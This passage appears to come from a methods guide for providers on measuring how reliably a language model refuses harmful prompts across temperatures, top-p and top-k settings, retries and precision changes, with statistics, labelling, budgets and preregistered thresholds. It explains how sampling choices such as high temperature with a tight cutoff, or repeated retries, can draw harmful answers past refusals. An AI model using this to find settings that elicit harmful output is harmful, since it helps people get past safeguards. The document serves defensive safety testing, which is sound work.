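| 1 | 0.1, 0.95 (the default), 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.1, 0.95, 1 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.95, 1 |

The grid includes temperatures below the default because refusals can fail there too. *Q-resafe* shows a model that behaved safely at its default temperature of 0.9 and gave an unsafe response at 0.7. A single example could be chance, but a model that usually answers a prompt it should refuse will do so even more often at a lower temperature.

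A top-p of 0.1 is worth testing at high temperature, where it can behave quite differently from greedy decoding, even though such a tight cutoff normally brings sampling close to it. In the invented example from the first section, T = 2 leaves the refusing opening with 9.0% of the probability and the answering opening with 0.9%. Their total is just short of 10%, so top-p 0.1 keeps both and adds 192 nonsense tokens to reach the cutoff. After rescaling, the answering opening has an 8.6% chance and nonsense only 1.7%, a result almost as bad for refusals as top-k 20. At top-p 0.05, only the refusing opening would remain.

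The worst value can therefore lie in a narrow band that a coarse grid misses, so a provider should test values on either side of any setting that does badly. If users can set top-k, the grid should also include T = 2 with top-k 20.

### Choosing the prompts

A set of 500 prompts might contain 250 that are clearly harmful, 100 borderline and 150 benign. Reasonable people disagree about whether a model should refuse borderline prompts, such as requests for copyrighted text. The provider should report results for these prompts separately, because they can account for most of the flips, as they did in Larsen's test. The benign prompts should include some that sound harmful, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfect.

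A provider learns little more from ten rewordings of one request than from one. Larsen removed near-duplicates with a text-similarity filter, and a provider can easily do the same. The network also advises evaluators to keep the prompts used for adjusting a test separate from those used for the final results. Here, that advice covers prompts used for adjusting the judge's instructions and for retraining. Keeping some prompts private reduces the risk that the model has already trained on them.

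### What a clean run shows

Suppose a prompt produces no failures in n responses at one setting. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

`upper bound = 1 - 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n`

If a prompt produces no failures in n responses at one setting, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at that setting is about 3/n. The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded. So 300 clean responses give an upper bound of about 1%. This approximation is poor for small samples. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 45% after five clean responses, so five are too few to clear a prompt.

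Even a 1% failure rate may be too high. A user who sends a prompt with that rate 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one failure. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses with no failures.

The calculation assumes independent draws, so each response should have its own seed. Sending the requests in random order helps keep a busy hour on the servers from affecting only one setting.

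### More prompts or more repeats

If a provider samples 300 responses to one prompt and finds no failures, that result applies only to that prompt. The provider can bound the average failure rate across similar requests by sampling one response to each of 300 different prompts, provided that the prompts are selected at random from those requests, though the model could still fail often on a particular prompt.

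For estimating an average, new prompts are worth more than repeats. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use a standard formula for the variance of an average score over N prompts with R responses each:

`variance = (B + W/R) / N`

B is the variance of the true failure rates across prompts, and W is the average of p(1 − p), the randomness within each prompt. Repeating the same prompts reduces only W's contribution, while adding new prompts reduces the contributions of both.

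Suppose that 10% of harmful prompts fail half the time and the other 90% fail 1% of the time, for an average of 5.9%. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, would be:

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 1.5 points |
| 250 | 5 | 1,250 | 1.1 points |
| 250 | unlimited | – | 0.9 points |
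| 1,250 | 1 | 1,250 | 0.7 points |

Zhou and colleagues measured the limit on real data by running 16 models five times on 99 coding problems with each of two prompt templates. For the median model, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%, compared with 38% in the invented refusal example. The coding test ran mostly at T = 0.3, where models are fairly consistent, so a provider needs its own estimate at the temperatures it tests.

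Repeats are still necessary, because a single response per prompt can't reveal flips or the effect of retrying. New prompts also cost money to write and check. Zhou and colleagues give the number of repeats that buys the most precision for a fixed budget:

`R = sqrt( (W / B) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a response) )`

In the example, W/B is 1.57. If a new prompt costs as much as 240 responses and the provider uses it at 12 settings, it costs as much as 20 responses per setting. The formula then gives R = 5.6, so five responses per setting is about right.

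A pilot can replace these guesses. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes running 100 random items ten times each to choose the number of repeats. It follows the rule in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) of adding repeats until W/R is much smaller than B. Larsen's minimums of three responses for a benchmark and ten for a deployment decision are meant for finding a prompt's usual label, which takes far fewer samples than ruling out rare failures.

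### Labelling the responses

Each response needs one label for its type (refusal, partial answer, full answer or degenerate text) and another for whether its content is harmful. A separate detector should identify degenerate text before responses go to the judge model.

The network recommends checking a judge against human labels on a representative sample. For refusals, that sample should include responses generated at the default temperature and at the highest temperatures, where unusual wording may cause the judge to mislabel responses. Fifty responses are too few, because the 45 agreements out of 50 that Howard and colleagues found are compatible with a true agreement rate from 79% to 96%.

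Providers can also use human labels to correct the judge's average with prediction-powered inference, a method the network suggests. Suppose the judge labels 6% of all responses harmful. On a random sample that people also labelled, the judge labels 7% harmful and people label 5%. In the method's simplest form, the provider subtracts this two-point overestimate from 6%, giving a corrected estimate of 4%.

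Judge errors affect the 3/n bound the most. A judge that wrongly labels 1% of refusals as harmful answers would flag at least one response in 95% of otherwise clean runs of 300. People should therefore read every response the judge flags in those runs. The judge may also miss harmful answers. If it catches only 80% of them, a clean run of 300 supports a bound of about 1.2%.

Labelling each distinct text only once keeps a judge that contradicts itself, as Larsen's did, from adding false flips.

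### Four rates for each setting

For each setting, a provider should report average harmful compliance (the share of responses to harmful prompts that are harmful answers), the flip rate, the any-of-n rate, the refusal rate on benign prompts and the share of degenerate text. It should report results for harmful and borderline prompts separately, and give two any-of-n rates, one counting all non-refusals and one counting only harmful answers.

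The any-of-n rate has to be calculated for each prompt and then averaged. Putting the average failure rate into the retry formula gives the wrong result unless every prompt is equally risky. In the example with an average of 5.9%, that shortcut gives

`1 - (1 - 0.059)^5 = 26%`

If 10% of prompts fail half the time and the rest fail 1% of the time, the first group has a 97% chance of failing at least once in five tries and the rest have a 4.9% chance. The average across all prompts is 14%.

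Confidence intervals can be wrong for a similar reason. Five responses to the same prompt tend to agree, so treating 250 prompts with five responses each as 1,250 independent results gives a standard error of 0.7 points. The correct figure is 1.1 points if the provider wants to generalize to all similar requests. It is 0.5 points if the provider cares only about these 250 prompts, because the choice of prompts then adds no uncertainty. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* draws the same distinction and recommends that evaluators state which one they are measuring. Refusal tests usually need to cover all similar requests, since real users will send other prompts.

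*evalci* (2026) introduces a Python library that correctly calculates confidence intervals for repeated responses. It cites Miller for the claim that these intervals can be over three times as wide as naive ones, but Miller's example concerns different questions about the same passage of text. With five repeats per prompt, the correct interval can be at most √5 (about 2.2) times as wide as the naive one, which is still enough of a difference to make noise look like a finding.

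Comparisons between settings should use the same prompts. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each item, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty. If two settings each have a standard error of 1.1 points and their results correlate at 0.7 across prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, compared with 1.5 for separate prompt sets. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that combining this approach with averaging over repeats helped even more, cutting the smallest detectable difference between typical models on a 164-question coding test from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

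### A two-stage budget

A provider can screen many prompts and settings with a few responses for each combination, then test further where refusals look weak. It doesn't need 300 responses for every prompt at every setting.

The screen runs each of 500 prompts five times at each of 12 settings, producing 30,000 responses. It shows which settings do badly on average and measures the any-of-5 rate directly. In the example, the 95% interval for the average failure rate on the 250 harmful prompts would extend about two percentage points either side of the estimate at each setting.

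The screen can't show that any one prompt is safe. If a prompt fails 10% of the time at one setting, there is a 59% chance that all five responses at that setting will be clean. If it fails 1% of the time at every setting, there is a 55% chance that all 60 of its responses will be clean.

In the follow-up, the provider runs the 50 least stable harmful and borderline prompts at the three worst settings, generating 300 new responses for each pair of prompt and setting, or 45,000 in total. Choosing by stability leaves out prompts that always produce harmful answers, but the provider already knows those fail and can start fixing the failures without further sampling.

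New responses are essential because the screen selects some prompts by chance. Suppose all 250 harmful prompts fail 5% of the time. At any one setting, about six will fail at least twice in five responses and appear to have a failure rate of 40% or more. Chance also affects which settings look worst. Estimating the failure rates from new responses removes this bias.

The follow-up gives useful estimates for individual prompts. With 30 failures in 300 responses, for example, the estimated rate is 10%, give or take about 3.4 points. It also allows an any-of-10 estimate, which five responses can't provide. If a prompt fails c times in n responses, the chance that k of those responses, picked at random, include a failure is

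`1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)`

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Six failures in 300 responses give an any-of-10 chance of 18.5%.

If a pair produces no failures in 300 samples, the provider can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. But the follow-up has 150 pairs, so some of those bounds will probably be wrong. To be 95% confident in all the bounds at once, the provider can claim only that each pair with no failures has a failure rate below 2.6%.

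The follow-up also can't estimate the average failure rate for ordinary requests, because its prompts were chosen for being unstable. It provides little information about the prompts that looked stable in the screen. To test those, the provider could pick 30 at random and run each one 300 times at the worst setting, which would take another 9,000 responses. If none of the 30 produced a failure, the provider could be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of the stable-looking prompts would show a failure in 300 runs at that setting.

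### Setting thresholds in advance

A provider that sets its thresholds after seeing the results can always choose ones it meets. The network describes preregistration as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before evaluators begin setting up the model. For a refusal test, the preregistration should also state what the provider will do about each kind of failure.

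| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The default passes, but some other settings fail | cap those settings or ban the combination |
| Average compliance passes, but the any-of-n rate fails at the default | add an output classifier or limit retries |
| The model usually answers certain harmful prompts, even under greedy decoding | retrain, and add a safeguard in the meantime |
| A fix makes the model refuse many more benign prompts | revise the fix before release |

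The thresholds should depend on the harm. For requests about weapons, a provider might require an upper bound below 1% for every prompt in the follow-up, at every setting tested. For copyrighted text, it might accept an any-of-5 rate of 5%. These figures are illustrations, and the network's guidance explicitly does not cover how to interpret results.

Setting a threshold for the upper bound on the failure rate works better than requiring zero failures, because a rule that allows no failures gives providers a reason to test less. A prompt that fails 0.5% of the time has a 98% chance of passing such a rule with five responses, but only a 22% chance with 300. If the rule instead requires an upper bound below 1%, five responses are never enough to pass.

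One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. The provider could bring it back below 1% with roughly 475 responses in total and no further failures, but it should decide in advance whether to allow the extra sampling, because otherwise it can keep sampling until it gets a lucky result.

The provider should repeat the test when it changes the model, number format, serving software, default settings or system prompt. Fine-tuned copies need their own tests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* traces the loss of safety mainly to new content in the training data, which differs for every customer. Changes to the number format are usually less worrying, but Prasad and Pal found one model that became much less safe at 4-bit precision.

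A retest can be smaller, covering only greedy decoding, the default and the three worst settings. With the same 500 prompts and five responses per prompt at each setting, that is 12,500 responses. Reusing the prompts makes the comparison with the earlier version more precise. But if the provider has retrained the model on the prompts that failed, it also needs new prompts, because the old ones would only show whether the model has learned those particular refusals.

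### Cost, rarely used settings and gibberish

The two stages together require 75,000 responses, slightly more than the 70,080 Larsen generated working alone. With that study's limit of 512 tokens per response, the total is at most about 38 million tokens, or under $400 at an assumed price of $10 per million. At the speed of SORRY-Bench's judge, labelling all the responses would take about half an hour. People's time is likely to cost more, especially for writing prompts and reading flagged responses. Reasoning models can also write many more tokens per response, so a small provider might start with 20 prompts in the follow-up instead of 50.

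Even if hardly anyone uses T = 2, providers shouldn't ignore it, because someone looking for a harmful answer can choose whichever setting works best. When providers estimate accidental harm to ordinary users, they can reasonably weight results by how often people use each setting. If too few people use a setting to make testing it worthwhile, providers can remove it without affecting many users.

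Gibberish can make a dangerous setting look safe. Suppose that at the default setting, 0.4% of responses are harmful answers and almost all responses are readable. At T = 2 with no cutoff, 88% of responses are gibberish and only 0.1% are harmful answers. The higher temperature is safer per request, but the harmful share of readable responses has doubled to 0.8%. A user who adds a tight cutoff could make the responses readable again, so the provider should test that combination before concluding that T = 2 is safe.

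### When the API fixes its settings

If users can't change the sampling settings, the provider only needs to test the default settings. The prompts, labels and thresholds stay the same, and the provider still needs to sample each prompt repeatedly because users can retry.

| What users can change | Settings in the screen | Screen | Follow-up | Total responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature up to 2, and top-p | 12 | 30,000 | 45,000 (3 settings) | 75,000 |
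| Temperature up to 1 only | 3 | 7,500 | 30,000 (2 settings) | 37,500 |
| Nothing | 1 | 2,500 | 15,000 (1 setting) | 17,500 |

An API with fixed sampling settings may still offer several reasoning modes, and each needs its own test. So does any reseller's version that runs the model on different software. For an open-weight model, there is no complete list of settings to test, so its developer should test the settings it ships with, the defaults of the main serving programs, and the extremes.

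By testing only one setting, the provider can use more prompts with fewer total responses. Five responses to each of 2,500 prompts make 12,500 responses, less than half as many as in the 12-setting screen. Using 2,500 prompts instead of 500 cuts the standard error of the average by more than half.

A provider can also look for weak refusals without sampling. Miller recommends using next-token probabilities where a single token decides the result, because this removes the randomness of sampling. A provider can read these probabilities from its own model even if its API doesn't return them. One pass over each prompt gives the probability of a refusing first token, and the provider can move the prompts with the lowest probabilities straight to the follow-up. It still has to generate full responses to measure the failure rate, because the first-token probability doesn't show how the rest of a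 response would turn out.
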